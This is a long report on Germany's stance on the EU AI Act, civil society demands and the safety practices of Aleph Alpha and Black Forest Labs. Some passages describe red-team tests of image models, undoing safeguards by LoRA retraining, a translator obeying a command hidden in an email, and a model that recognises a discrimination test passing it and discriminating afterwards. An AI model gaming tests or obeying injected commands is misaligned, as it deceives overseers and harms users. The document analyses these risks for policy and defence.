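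The FDP had more than one objection. Brussels Signal's *Germany endorses AI Act but not all think it's so smart* (2024) says the party blocked approval on civil liberties grounds. Germany had wanted a complete ban on real-time facial recognition in public, but the deal allowed exceptions for serious crimes. Wissing, however, mostly talked about innovation, and Agence Europe (2024) reported that Berlin and Paris wanted to revisit the rules for general-purpose AI because they feared for their national champions.

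When German coalition partners can't agree on an EU law, Germany usually abstains. In the Council this works much like a vote against, because a law needs a qualified majority. If France and a few others had also withheld their support, the Act could have failed, with little time to renegotiate it before the European Parliament elections in June.

On 26 January, the KI Bundesverband (2024), the association of German AI companies, criticised how the Act defined AI but asked whether the Act's failure might cause greater "collateral damage". A delay could leave companies uncertain for months about AI products they wanted to introduce. The association had given the opening talk at the economics ministry's meeting in April, so Wissing could hardly claim to be holding out on behalf of the whole industry.

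He dropped his opposition four days later. He called the result an "acceptable compromise" and said he had achieved improvements for small and medium-sized businesses, without giving details (Ersen, Rinke and Chambers, *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act*, 2024). He also promised to use the "maximum scope to avoid double regulation" when Germany implemented the Act (Bloomberg, *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition*, 2024). On 2 February the member states approved the deal unanimously (Bertuzzi, 2024).

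### What happened to the rules

In the late summer of 2024, Aleph Alpha, the company the government had most wanted to protect, announced that it would concentrate on software that helps companies and public authorities use AI models. Fortune described this as the end of the company's attempt to compete with the leading developers. A lack of money is a likelier explanation than regulation, because the duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

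Aleph Alpha was then fairly cooperative. It helped draft the code of practice at the invitation of the EU's AI Office, according to its *A Signature and a Stance*. In July 2025 it told the office that it would sign the chapters on transparency and copyright but not the one on systemic risk, since it no longer built frontier models (Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, also lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the signatories).

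The final arrangement has a little in common with the November paper, since providers rely on a code that they helped to write and faced no fines for the first year. But a company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the law. The AI Office has also been able to impose fines since August 2026, whereas the three governments wanted to decide on sanctions only after an observation period. It is too early to tell how firmly the office will use this power.

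Germany has since pushed to delay another part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses. Friedrich Merz's government took office in May 2025, and at a summit in Berlin that November it joined France in asking for a twelve-month delay. In the same week the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. One reason for a delay was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they need to show that they comply. Brantner had warned in 2023 that writing these standards would not be trivial, because companies, consumers and other groups from many countries have to reach a consensus.

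The Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI part of the omnibus in May 2026. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Glismann and Köver, 2026) describes weaker and much later duties for industry. Rules for sensitive uses such as hiring are delayed by sixteen months, until December 2027. The omnibus also simplifies obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

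The omnibus does more than delay the rules for machinery. Two European trade union officials explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) that it takes machines and their AI safety components out of the high-risk rules that apply directly. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the EU's separate law on machinery. The officials give the example of a forklift truck whose AI is supposed to detect people and brake. If it fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind boxes, there may be no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards voluntarily in the meantime, but workers can't rely on them to do so.

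Machine builders can reasonably object to two laws for one machine, and Wissing had promised to avoid this sort of double regulation. The change is especially valuable to Germany because of the size of its engineering industry. The weakness of the change is that the EU removed the old safeguards before it had written the new ones.

Few people seem happy with the omnibus. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry thinks the EU is deregulating too slowly, while digital rights groups think it has gone too far. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes mostly cosmetic. She thinks that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. A second part of the package, on data, is still under negotiation. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* that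 the member states agreed in October 2026 on a position that would make it easier to train AI on personal data.

The omnibus didn't change the date when enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models starts. For now, the EU therefore has nearly the reverse of what Germany asked for in 2023. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans won't have to meet the Act's conditions for high-risk systems for another year, while the company that trained the underlying model can already be fined.

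## German civil society in the AI Act debate

In November 2023, consumer advocates, authors, researchers and digital rights groups protested against the German government's plan to let developers of foundation models regulate themselves. Most had taken up the AI Act for other reasons, such as unfair credit decisions, facial recognition, monitoring at work, or the unpaid use of books and pictures. Like KIRA, which worries about catastrophes, they wanted binding duties for companies that develop foundation models. But AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decisions, argues that talk of human extinction mostly helps the AI industry.

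### What the groups wanted

AlgorithmWatch published its demands in spring 2023, while the European Parliament was still working out its position. The organisation endorsed recommendations by an international group of experts, including Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute. The experts wanted the law to cover how companies develop a model as well as how others use it, and to stop developers from escaping responsibility with a standard disclaimer. They also warned lawmakers against endorsing narrow tests that companies could treat as a formality.

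Like KIRA, the consumer federation vzbv thought that often only the developer can fix a model's general flaws, such as a tendency to give out plans for a bomb. In its *Recommendations to Improve the AI Act* (July 2023), vzbv wanted every provider of a foundation model to look for reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them, with the help of experts with no ties to the industry. It also endorsed the Parliament's list of properties that models should have. The list included "corrigibility", a word AI safety researchers use to describe systems that people can correct or switch off.

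The Berlin think tank interface, then called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, came closest to AI safety in the narrow sense. Its paper *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert 2023) sorted nine risks under unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. Maham and Küspert wanted direct rules for providers but thought a law would not be enough, so they also suggested education programmes, redistribution, funding for safety research and international agreements.

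The trade union federation DGB mainly wanted a clause that would let member states make their own rules for AI at work, as they already can under EU data protection law (DGB). When foundation models became the main dispute, DGB (2023) also sent a proposal on them. The federation pointed out that the Act would take effect only two years after its adoption, while governments were discussing quicker, partly voluntary arrangements in the EU and the G7.

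Authors and artists organised early. In Initiative Urheberrecht's *Urheber:innen und Künstler:innen fordern Maßnahmen zum Schutz vor generativer KI* (2023), a letter of 19 April, an alliance of more than 40 associations asked the EU institutions for protection from generative AI. That autumn it strongly backed the Parliament's text but wanted clearer transparency duties, and it proposed wording for them in Initiative Urheberrecht's *Formulierungsvorschläge für den AI Act (Version vom 14. Juni 2023)* (2023).

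The trade associations mostly sided with the government. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, backed the three-country paper in a statement of 23 November, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023). He called tiered rules for foundation models a wrong turn, arguing that a model's size does not measure its risk. The KI Bundesverband (German AI Association) also opposed the tiers, and its representative Daniel Abbou had signed an industry letter against the Parliament's draft that summer (*Open Letter EU AI Act* (2023)). But many of the association's more than 400 members build on other companies' models, so its statement of 30 November called for developers to give these firms enough documentation to comply with the law and manage their liability (German AI Association, 2023).

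### The letters of November 2023

AlgorithmWatch criticised both sides of the November dispute in *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023), published on 20 November. It said Germany, France and Italy were "reckless" to risk the whole law. It also objected to the Spanish draft, which reserved strict duties for "high-impact" models. It found the criteria vague and thought they described the model rather than its effects on society. It pointed out that a large model may be fairly safe, while someone with bad intentions can do a lot of harm with an average one. It also warned that developers could use their terms of service to avoid responsibility for what customers did, and objected that the draft concentrated on future models when current ones already relied on private data and on badly treated data workers.

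AlgorithmWatch and Bitkom agreed that a model's size is a poor guide to its risk. Bitkom concluded that the law should focus on applications. AlgorithmWatch wanted developers and the firms using their models to each be responsible for what they control. It also wanted regulators, affected groups and civil society to help write the codes of conduct.

Four days later, an alliance of book authors and translators wrote to Chancellor Scholz, his ministers Habeck and Wissing, and the leaders of France and Italy. The alliance represents 15 associations with 16,500 members in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, according to Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung*. The alliance objected that the three-country paper contained no sanctions for breaches of copyright or data protection, and asked the governments to change their position. It also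 put the letter online as a petition, Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *European cultural communities call for human centric and culture-friendly AI regulation #AIACT* (2023). Three days before it closed, the petition had 4,265 supporters, 3,640 of them in Germany, against a target of 50,000.

Other protests followed within a week. On 26 November Atomium, a European organisation for science, media and democracy, wrote to the three leaders that companies left to regulate themselves might put profit before public safety (Davies, 2023, *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*). AI experts sent the German government their warning of a "historic failure" on 28 November. Table.Media reported on 30 November that Germany's data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation.

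Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, asked colleagues to sign a petition (*Help against watering down the AI act!*). In Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), he argued that the three governments' plan would shift the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies. The KI Bundesverband had a similar but milder concern.

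### What they got

The table compares the groups' main demands with the final Act.

| Demand | Made by | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties for developers of models | AlgorithmWatch, vzbv, Maham and Küspert, Netzwerk Autorenrechte | Yes, with fines since August 2026 |
| Risk assessment for every foundation model | vzbv | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Independent experts in the assessment | vzbv | Not required by the Act itself |
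| Strict duties based on effects on society | AlgorithmWatch | Mainly based on computation used in training, though the number of users can count |
| Shared responsibility of developers and deployers | AlgorithmWatch | Partly, as developers must give documentation to firms that build on their models |
| A role for civil society in writing codes | AlgorithmWatch | The AI Office may invite it |
| Clearer transparency for generative AI | Initiative Urheberrecht | A public summary of training content and a copyright policy |
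| A right to have decisions explained | vzbv | For some high-risk uses |
| Collective lawsuits by consumer groups | vzbv | Yes |
| Stricter national rules for AI at work | DGB | Yes |

The groups did well where EU law already offered a precedent. The workplace clause resembles the one in data protection law, and to allow collective lawsuits the EU only had to add the AI Act to the list in an existing directive. They did less well on models below the upper tier. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section must document it but doesn't have to test it for dangerous or discriminatory answers, although vzbv wanted such tests to be mandatory.

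It's hard to tell how much of this the groups achieved themselves. In most of its recommendations, vzbv asked negotiators to adopt wording that the Parliament had already voted for. DGB (2024) reported that the Act takes up its central demand, which is true but doesn't show that the DGB was the reason.

The timing gives authors and artists a better claim to have influenced the government. On 26 January 2024, with the German vote in doubt, Initiative Urheberrecht's 44 associations, which have more than 140,000 members, joined media companies in asking the government to approve the Act (Initiative Urheberrecht's *Open letter to the Federal Government* (2024)). Wissing dropped his opposition four days later. But the KI Bundesverband also warned on 26 January of the damage that could follow if the Act failed, and a minister from a pro-business party probably paid more attention to the AI companies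 it represents.

The lobby register records whom the groups contacted. In 2024 the consumer federation sent out five papers. The first went to the Chancellery, four ministries and members of the Bundestag (vzbv's *KI verbraucherfreundlich regulieren* (2024)). AlgorithmWatch lists three papers, and only the last, from October 2025, went to a ministry (AlgorithmWatch's *Gemeinwohlorientierte und effektive Umsetzung der EU KI-Verordnung* (2024)). All eight papers came after the December 2023 deal on the AI Act, so they don't show that either group influenced it.

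### Does talk of extinction help the industry?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI models. AlgorithmWatch refused to sign. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that "horror scenarios" distract from harms that need attention now, and called the danger of systems getting out of control extremely unrealistic. His colleague Angela Müller thought a pause would mainly help companies keep the power to decide what counts as "ethical" AI.

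In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, a piece for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In 1953, tobacco executives responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about enormous future dangers, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

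The companies clearly benefit if politicians see them as the only ones who understand the danger. But Kayser-Bril has no direct evidence that they planned this, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story helped them. He also writes that von der Leyen pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months later. If he means the digital omnibus, it came more than two years later, and its supporters cited costs and missing standards rather than extinction.

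The German dispute of 2023 fits his account badly. Aleph Alpha and Bitkom opposed rules for foundation models, arguing that the risks lie in applications, while KIRA, which takes extinction risk seriously, wanted binding rules for developers. If talk of catastrophe was meant to keep the EU from regulating models, it probably had the opposite effect by helping to bring about the Act's stricter tier.

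AlgorithmWatch has since refined its argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to treating superintelligence as inevitable. They also object to longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today, and they object most to the arithmetic behind it.

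Suppose a government can either save 10,000 lives for certain or reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the second option saves 8,000 lives on average, so the government should choose the first. If 10 trillion future people also count, the second option saves about 10 million, far more than the first. But if the reduction is really one in ten billion, it saves only about 1,000, and the first option is better again. Nobody can measure the true reduction. Loi and colleagues point out that surveys of AI researchers collect opinions, not frequencies like those from repeated coin tosses. They add that human dignity and rights don't fit into such a calculation.

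This is a good objection to letting such calculations settle policy, but a weaker reason to neglect the danger. A reduction of one in a thousand in the probability of extinction would save, on average, 8 million of the people alive today, so one can worry about extinction without counting future generations. The one in a thousand is also a guess, but governments have to guess about any technology without a track record. Loi and colleagues also guess when they call it comparably plausible that human rights violations could weaken democracy until societies can no longer cope with a catastrophe.

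Maham and Küspert's risk map suggests a way to avoid the choice. They trace discrimination and serious accidents to the same cause, which is that nobody can yet make general-purpose models behave reliably as intended. A duty to test models and fix any faults found would therefore help with both. For the bank's chatbot, one test programme could check whether it gives worse fraud warnings in Turkish and whether it sometimes empties an account by mistake.

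The two camps need some of the same research as well. Loi and colleagues cite the British Alignment Project as an example of funding for the problem of superintelligence. The project also pays for the Tübingen work on test awareness, which matters just as much for fairness because a model that recognises a discrimination test could pass it and discriminate afterwards.

AlgorithmWatch can reply that even under a shared duty, someone must decide what to test first. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons won't reveal that it marks down job applications from women. The choice of models matters too. In November 2023 KIRA's Daniel Privitera told Table.Media that strict rules should apply only to the strongest models. That makes sense for catastrophic risks but not for discrimination, since a smaller model can be just as biased. The Act largely leaves discrimination to its rules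 on high-risk uses such as hiring, and those rules don't apply until December 2027. Present harms have therefore lost out to some extent, though complaints about bureaucracy contributed more to the delay than fear of extinction did.

Loi and colleagues also argue that money gives the long-term view too much influence. They report that the American funder Coefficient Giving has put $336 million into AI safety research. Funding among German think tanks is more mixed. The think tank interface had an income of €1.86 million in 2024, according to its *Financial Transparency*. This was about 13 times what KIRA received in donations that year, although interface also works on cybersecurity, chips, online platforms and surveillance. Foundations provided 72 percent of interface's income, public bodies 19 percent and companies 1 percent.

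Coefficient Giving alone gave interface €219,000, more than KIRA's total donations in 2024. The think tank says its funders have no influence on its positions, and the 2024 money came too late to explain a risk map from 2023. Still, Coefficient Giving, which AlgorithmWatch associates with neglect of present harms, supports an organisation that put discrimination first on its list of risks. Authors' groups have a different kind of strength, because a letter on behalf of 140,000 people matters to politicians even if few of those people have read it.

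### The omnibus and supervision in Germany

By late 2025 the groups had to defend the Act, including parts they had found too weak. That November, the Chaos Computer Club (2025) and Digitale Gesellschaft (2025) published an open letter in which digital rights groups asked the Commission to stop reopening the AI Act and the EU's privacy laws, enforce existing protections, and give civil society a proper say. The Commission proposed the omnibus despite the letter.

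In March 2026, AlgorithmWatch joined eight other organisations in opposing a plan to move high-risk products from the AI Act to separate laws for each sector (*Offener Brief*, 2026). They included less usual allies such as the technical inspection companies' association TÜV-Verband and the inspection company DEKRA. The organisations argued that most of the existing laws, for example on toys and radio equipment, contain no specific requirements for AI. Each sector would have to write its own, with different deadlines and tests, so companies would face more bureaucracy rather than less.

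Inspection companies may earn money from testing AI, so they had an interest in supporting this position, but the argument is sound. The argument also let AlgorithmWatch use the industry's complaint about bureaucracy against the proposal. The signatories got part of what they wanted. The omnibus moved machinery out of the directly applicable rules but kept toys and lifts under them, with a later deadline.

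In Germany, the groups concentrated on who would supervise compliance with the Act. The bans on certain uses had applied since February 2025, but Germany had no authority that could take complaints about them until the KI-MIG took effect in July 2026. Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch gave evidence to the Bundestag's digital committee in March 2026. In *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* (2026), she welcomed a central contact point at the Bundesnetzagentur but objected to the agency's role in supervising the state's own high-risk AI, for instance in policing, asylum and border control.

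The government's draft gave this job to a new chamber made up of the agency's president and two vice-presidents. Sombetzki doubted that they had the right expertise, since one of the vice-presidents was responsible only for energy. She also doubted their independence, because the government has the final say over these appointments. She preferred the data protection authorities, which the AI Act names first for such cases. The Bundestag elects the federal data protection commissioner, who has a separate budget. However, AI specialists are scarce, and dividing supervision among more authorities would make the shortage worse.

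Sombetzki also asked for a compulsory public register of AI systems used by federal authorities. Each entry would describe the system's purpose, its effects on people's rights and who is responsible for it. The Netherlands already has a national register. The EU is planning a database, but it will cover only some high-risk systems and contain little information about each. A German register would leave out systems used by the states, which run most of the police, because the federal government currently lacks the power to set up a joint register with them.

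AlgorithmWatch and the consumer federation vzbv both wanted an independent advisory board and an easy way to complain. The draft contained only a general duty to involve civil society, unions, business and researchers. Sombetzki wanted board members to have the right to question the authorities and see reports from the regulatory sandbox, so that they could judge its work properly. vzbv also still wanted the national centre of technical expertise that the Data Ethics Commission had recommended in 2019.

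These demands barely concern general-purpose models, because the AI Office in Brussels supervises those. In August 2026, after the German law had taken effect, Bündnis F5, the digital rights alliance that published *Grundrechtsschutz in dem KI-Verordnung Durchführungsgesetz stärken* (2024), still listed serious gaps in the AI Act's protection of fundamental rights and wanted to close them through enforcement in both Germany and the EU.

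## How German AI companies handle safety

Civil society groups argued about the duties of AI developers, and a few of those developers are German. Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg trains language models, and Black Forest Labs in Freiburg trains image generators. DeepL in Cologne is best known for machine translation, and Helsing in Munich supplies armed forces with AI software and drones.

### Aleph Alpha

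Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in 2019, according to Europe Alternatives' *Aleph Alpha*. In 2024 the company stopped competing with the leading developers but kept training models. On 3 October 2026 it released Kolibri, a language model for German and English that anyone can download, change and use commercially.

Kolibri is a mixture-of-experts model, made up largely of small sub-networks. Each layer has 384 of them and sends each token to six, so only 3.46 billion of the model's 78.1 billion parameters work on any one token. Aleph Alpha's own results include 96.9 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition and 85.9 percent on a programming benchmark, according to TestingCatalog's *Aleph Alpha releases open-weight Kolibri with 1M context* (2026). According to LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026), the model's advantages are its German, its compliance with European law and its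 efficiency, but it isn't the strongest reasoning model with downloadable weights.

Kolibri is nowhere near the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ training operations. Aleph Alpha trained it on about 24 trillion tokens, and only the active parameters add to the computation:

6 × (3.46 × 10⁹) × (24 × 10¹²) ≈ 5 × 10²³

That is 5 percent of the threshold. A model of the same total size that used every parameter for every token would have needed about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the threshold.

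Aleph Alpha may not stay German for long. On 16 September 2026 it signed a merger agreement with Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses. The combined company would use Cohere's name and have headquarters in Berlin and Toronto, with a research centre in Heidelberg (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Cohere's shareholders would own about 90 percent of it. The Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl and already invests in Aleph Alpha, plans to contribute €500 million. The deal still needed regulators' approval when the companies signed it (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*).

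Aleph Alpha emphasizes getting Kolibri to admit when it doesn't know something. The company trained it on examples of declining to answer and used a procedure called Merlin-Arthur to teach it to withhold answers it has no evidence for. On a test of factual knowledge, Kolibri avoided a wrong answer on 44 percent of the questions, compared with 14.8 percent for its predecessor. That is a big improvement, but it implies wrong answers on more than half of the questions, and a clerk in a benefits office can't easily tell which answers are wrong.

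With an earlier model, Pharia, Aleph Alpha was more worried about refusals. It published one version with added safety guardrails and one without, and described the second as suitable for critical applications because it had no "risk of shutdown behavior", apparently meaning that it wouldn't refuse to answer. An engineer who designs airbags can reasonably want a model that answers questions about explosives. But someone with worse intentions could also use this version without having to remove any guardrails. They only had to ignore its licence, which, according to Aleph Alpha's *Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control*, allowed non-commercial research and education.

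### Black Forest Labs

Black Forest Labs is much closer to the front of its field. Its team had worked on Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on datasets from the German non-profit LAION, and launched the company in August 2024 with the model FLUX.1. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) presented a model that learns from images, video and audio together. The company released FLUX 3.1 Image in December 2026. According to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), the model scores above Google's Nano Banana 2.1 in outside rankings. The company describes the model's quality as better than "almost every other model", so a few models are presumably still better.

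Black Forest Labs has raised more than $450 million, mostly from investors including the American firms Andreessen Horowitz and Salesforce Ventures. Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) puts its valuation at $3.25 billion in December 2025 and its staff at 100, in Freiburg and San Francisco. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names a company in San Francisco as the provider of FLUX 3 and the Freiburg company only as its EU representative.

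### What the companies publish

The EU has two voluntary codes, one for general-purpose AI models and a newer one on marking AI-generated content. Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs signed both. DeepL and Helsing are on neither list of signatories. The European Commission publishes the first list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the second on a page it last updated in November (European Commission, 2026).

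Their absence doesn't prove that they neglect safety. A model that can only translate may not count as general-purpose under the AI Act, but it can still do harm, for example by dropping the "not" from a dosage instruction or by obeying a command hidden in an email instead of translating it. The Act also exempts military systems such as Helsing's, even though they are meant to be dangerous, so the checks on them have to come mainly from the law of war and from the armed forces that buy them.

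The table compares what Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs have published. In a frontier safety policy, a developer commits to extra precautions, or to stopping, if its models turn out to have certain dangerous abilities.

| | Aleph Alpha | Black Forest Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Published evaluations | Kolibri's scores in mathematics, programming, German and factual reliability | FLUX.2 compared with rival models on unlawful sexual images |
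| Model documentation | Model card and 189-page technical report for Kolibri | Summary of FLUX 3's training data |
| Safeguards against misuse | Guardrails in one of two versions of Pharia | Filtered training data, retraining, content filters, licences, takedown requests |
| Outside testing | Ran Kolibri's benchmarks itself | Hired two firms to attack its models |
| Frontier safety policy | Told the AI Office it would not sign the code's chapter on systemic risk | General policy on responsible development, with no thresholds for dangerous abilities |
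| Code for general-purpose models | Signed | Signed |
| Code on marking AI content | Signed | Signed |

Aleph Alpha's reservation about the chapter on systemic risk isn't on the Commission's list. This makes little difference for now, because the chapter applies only to models in the upper tier.

Aleph Alpha has become more open about its models. Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, noticed that the company had told investors it was committed to open source, but he couldn't find its language model Luminous anywhere. For Pharia, the index found a fair model card but no scientific paper. Kolibri's documentation is far more detailed and includes facts that are awkward for the company. Kumar (2026), in *Aleph Alpha Kolibri*, points out that the company calls the model sovereign but used a Google model to rephrase English training text, a French one for German text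 and a Chinese one to label data for its quality filters. Kolibri may therefore have picked up some of those models' mistakes, which would make it a less independent check on their answers than its European origin suggests.

### Which safeguards survive a download

A company that offers a model over the internet can check every request, ban users and change the model overnight. It has no such control over copies that people download. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't withdraw every copy if someone finds a flaw after release. This lack of control attracts some customers. Kumar recommends Kolibri to ministries partly because nobody else can change it or switch it off.

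Black Forest Labs first filters its training data to remove several kinds of nude and pornographic pictures, as well as known child sexual abuse material. For the abuse material, it uses tools from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity it joined in March 2025 (Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025)). A model trained without such pictures is worse at making them, and nobody can switch this safeguard off after downloading the model. But the model can sometimes combine harmless elements of its training data into an unlawful picture, and people can train it further on the material the company removed.

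Next, the company retrains the model several times to suppress certain concepts. This safeguard is also part of the downloaded file, but it is probably more fragile, because a suppressed ability may remain in the model, as the memorised pictures did in Stable Diffusion.

Further training is cheap, and most people do it for harmless reasons, such as teaching a model a drawing style. A common method is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. It leaves a table of the model's weights, W, as it is and adds a correction made from two much smaller tables:

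new weights = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A might have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent as many as W. One person can therefore train a small file that changes how the model behaves, and thousands of others can use it without training anything.

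The remaining safeguards depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Black Forest Labs supplies filters that detect forbidden content, but they are separate from the model, so anyone who runs it on their own computer can leave them out. The licences for its most capable downloadable models require filters and prohibit unlawful use. A business that breaks these terms risks its money and reputation, but an anonymous user can ignore them. The company released two of the five FLUX.2 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such conditions. On its own service, it attaches data to each picture that identifies it as AI-made, but people who download a model only get links to tools for doing this.

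Black Forest Labs' *Responsible AI Development Policy* (2025) describes much the same sequence of steps before, during and after release. The company also looks for abuse of its downloadable models and asks websites to take down what it finds. Takedowns can make a harmful adapter harder to get, but they don't help once people have copied it.

The newest downloadable model illustrates how hard the problem is. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a model with 5.6 billion parameters that can run on a home computer with 8 gigabytes of video memory. The release includes a base version meant for further training. Customers want to retrain such a model on their own products or characters, and a company can't easily allow this while preventing retraining for any other purpose.

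### Tests and incidents

Black Forest Labs hired the firm Cinder to test the FLUX.2 models before release. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts meant to produce child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Some were direct requests, some were disguised, and others included a picture to alter. People judged the results. The five FLUX.2 models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular downloadable models, and the smallest ones did best. Retraining had reduced failures by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions of the same models.

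These results are good, but they are hard to translate into an actual risk because the published comparison gives each model's failure rate relative to the worst one, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. If an early version of FLUX.2 failed on 20 percent of the prompts, for example, a 77 percent reduction would leave a failure rate of 4.6 percent, and a 98 percent reduction would leave 0.4 percent. Even at 0.4 percent, someone who tried 500 prompts would have about an 87 percent chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. An online service could block this person after the first few attempts, but nobody monitors attempts on a home computer.

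Cinder's tests also left out the most obvious way round the safeguards, which is to retrain a model or add a LoRA. Black Forest Labs says the evaluation couldn't directly measure this, but it expects its safeguards to make such attacks harder than with other models, because an attacker would need more skill, data and computing power. That prediction is plausible, but the company could test it fairly easily before the next release by giving a few specialists a fixed budget to try to undo the safeguards.

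The comparison with rivals is also meant to show that the releases add little risk, since less safe models are already available. This argument has some force, because someone looking for an unprotected model would probably pick another one. However, any developer can make it as long as someone else's model is less safe. It also doesn't account for image quality, which matters because a more realistic picture of a real person can do more harm than a clumsy one.

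ActiveFence, another firm that Black Forest Labs hired, reports that its tests before major launches found dangerous outputs that ordinary safeguards had missed. It makes this claim while advertising its services, so it has an incentive to report such findings. Both firms depend on Black Forest Labs for access and payment, so a test by researchers who rely on it for neither would be more convincing.

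The best-known incident began in August 2024, when X built FLUX into its chatbot Grok and users flooded the platform with realistic pictures. *Flux (text-to-image model)* mentions one of Donald Trump posing with guns. X could have filtered these requests because it ran FLUX as a service rather than offering it as a download. The episode is therefore weak evidence against downloadable models, but it shows that a developer's own safeguards achieve little if a large customer doesn't want strict ones.

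Outsiders can't check the first safeguard, the filtering of the training data, because they don't know what the data was. The European Open Source AI Index found no list of sources for FLUX.2's largest downloadable model (European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX*). The summary that the AI Act requires for FLUX 3 is only a little more informative. It mentions more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video, much of it from suppliers under confidential agreements. On illegal content, it refers readers to the company's general policy, which gives no figures either. Providers are supposed to complete the summary before the model goes on sale in the EU, but it is dated 1 August 2026, about two weeks after sales began and the day before the AI Office could start imposing fines.

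### What the companies say about regulation

In 2023 Aleph Alpha lobbied against rules for foundation models, but in July 2025 it announced that it would sign the code, writing that "progress does not come from resisting rules, but from engaging with them". It particularly liked that the code's obligations grow with the size of the provider and that the AI Office planned to enforce them through dialogue. A year later Sven Körner of Aleph Alpha defended the rules on marking AI content as "basic tech hygiene" (Körner, in *Transparency as One Pillar of Sovereign AI*).

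Körner also calls trust the strongest selling point of European AI, which helps explain the change. Aleph Alpha sells to ministries and regulated industries, which want a supplier that obeys the rules. The parts of the code that the company accepted cover documentation and copyright, so they cost far less to follow than tests for dangerous abilities. Critics of its lobbying, such as Corporate Europe Observatory, can fairly say that the company embraced regulation after the rules had turned out to be bearable.

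In February 2026, Black Forest Labs described open research and development as the basis for competition, innovation and security in AI. It also argued that its tests with Cinder prove that a model can be capable, open and safe at once. The tests show this for only one kind of misuse, and only as long as nobody modifies the model.

Aleph Alpha does not mention catastrophic risk in its statements on the two codes, nor does Black Forest Labs in its policy or its account of the Cinder tests. This is understandable for Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, but a little more surprising for Aleph Alpha, which trained Kolibri to use tools and carry out tasks as an agent.

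### Do companies behind the frontier need the same measures?

One argument is that companies with weaker models don't need to test for the worst dangers, because those come from abilities that such models lack. If a model can't give a biologist any useful help with a weapon, an expensive test for this is a waste of money. If better models are already free to download, holding back a weaker one protects nobody. A small company would also have to divert money to such tests from other work, perhaps on the mistakes its model actually makes.

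The argument for the opposite answer is that the most capable models keep improving. In December 2023, GPT-4 was one of two models above the AI Act's threshold. Kolibri is almost certainly much better at competition mathematics than GPT-4 was then, yet it used a twentieth of the computation that triggers the strict duties. Anyone who thought GPT-4 needed careful testing needs a reason to think Kolibri doesn't. A reasonable one is that people have now used models of that standard for years without a catastrophe, but most of that experience is with models that companies run on their own servers, where they can correct mistakes.

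Many harms also have little to do with how a model ranks, as AlgorithmWatch argued in 2023. A mediocre image generator can still be used to humiliate someone. A company's size is an even worse guide to risk, since Black Forest Labs has only about 100 employees but is close to the frontier in image generation.

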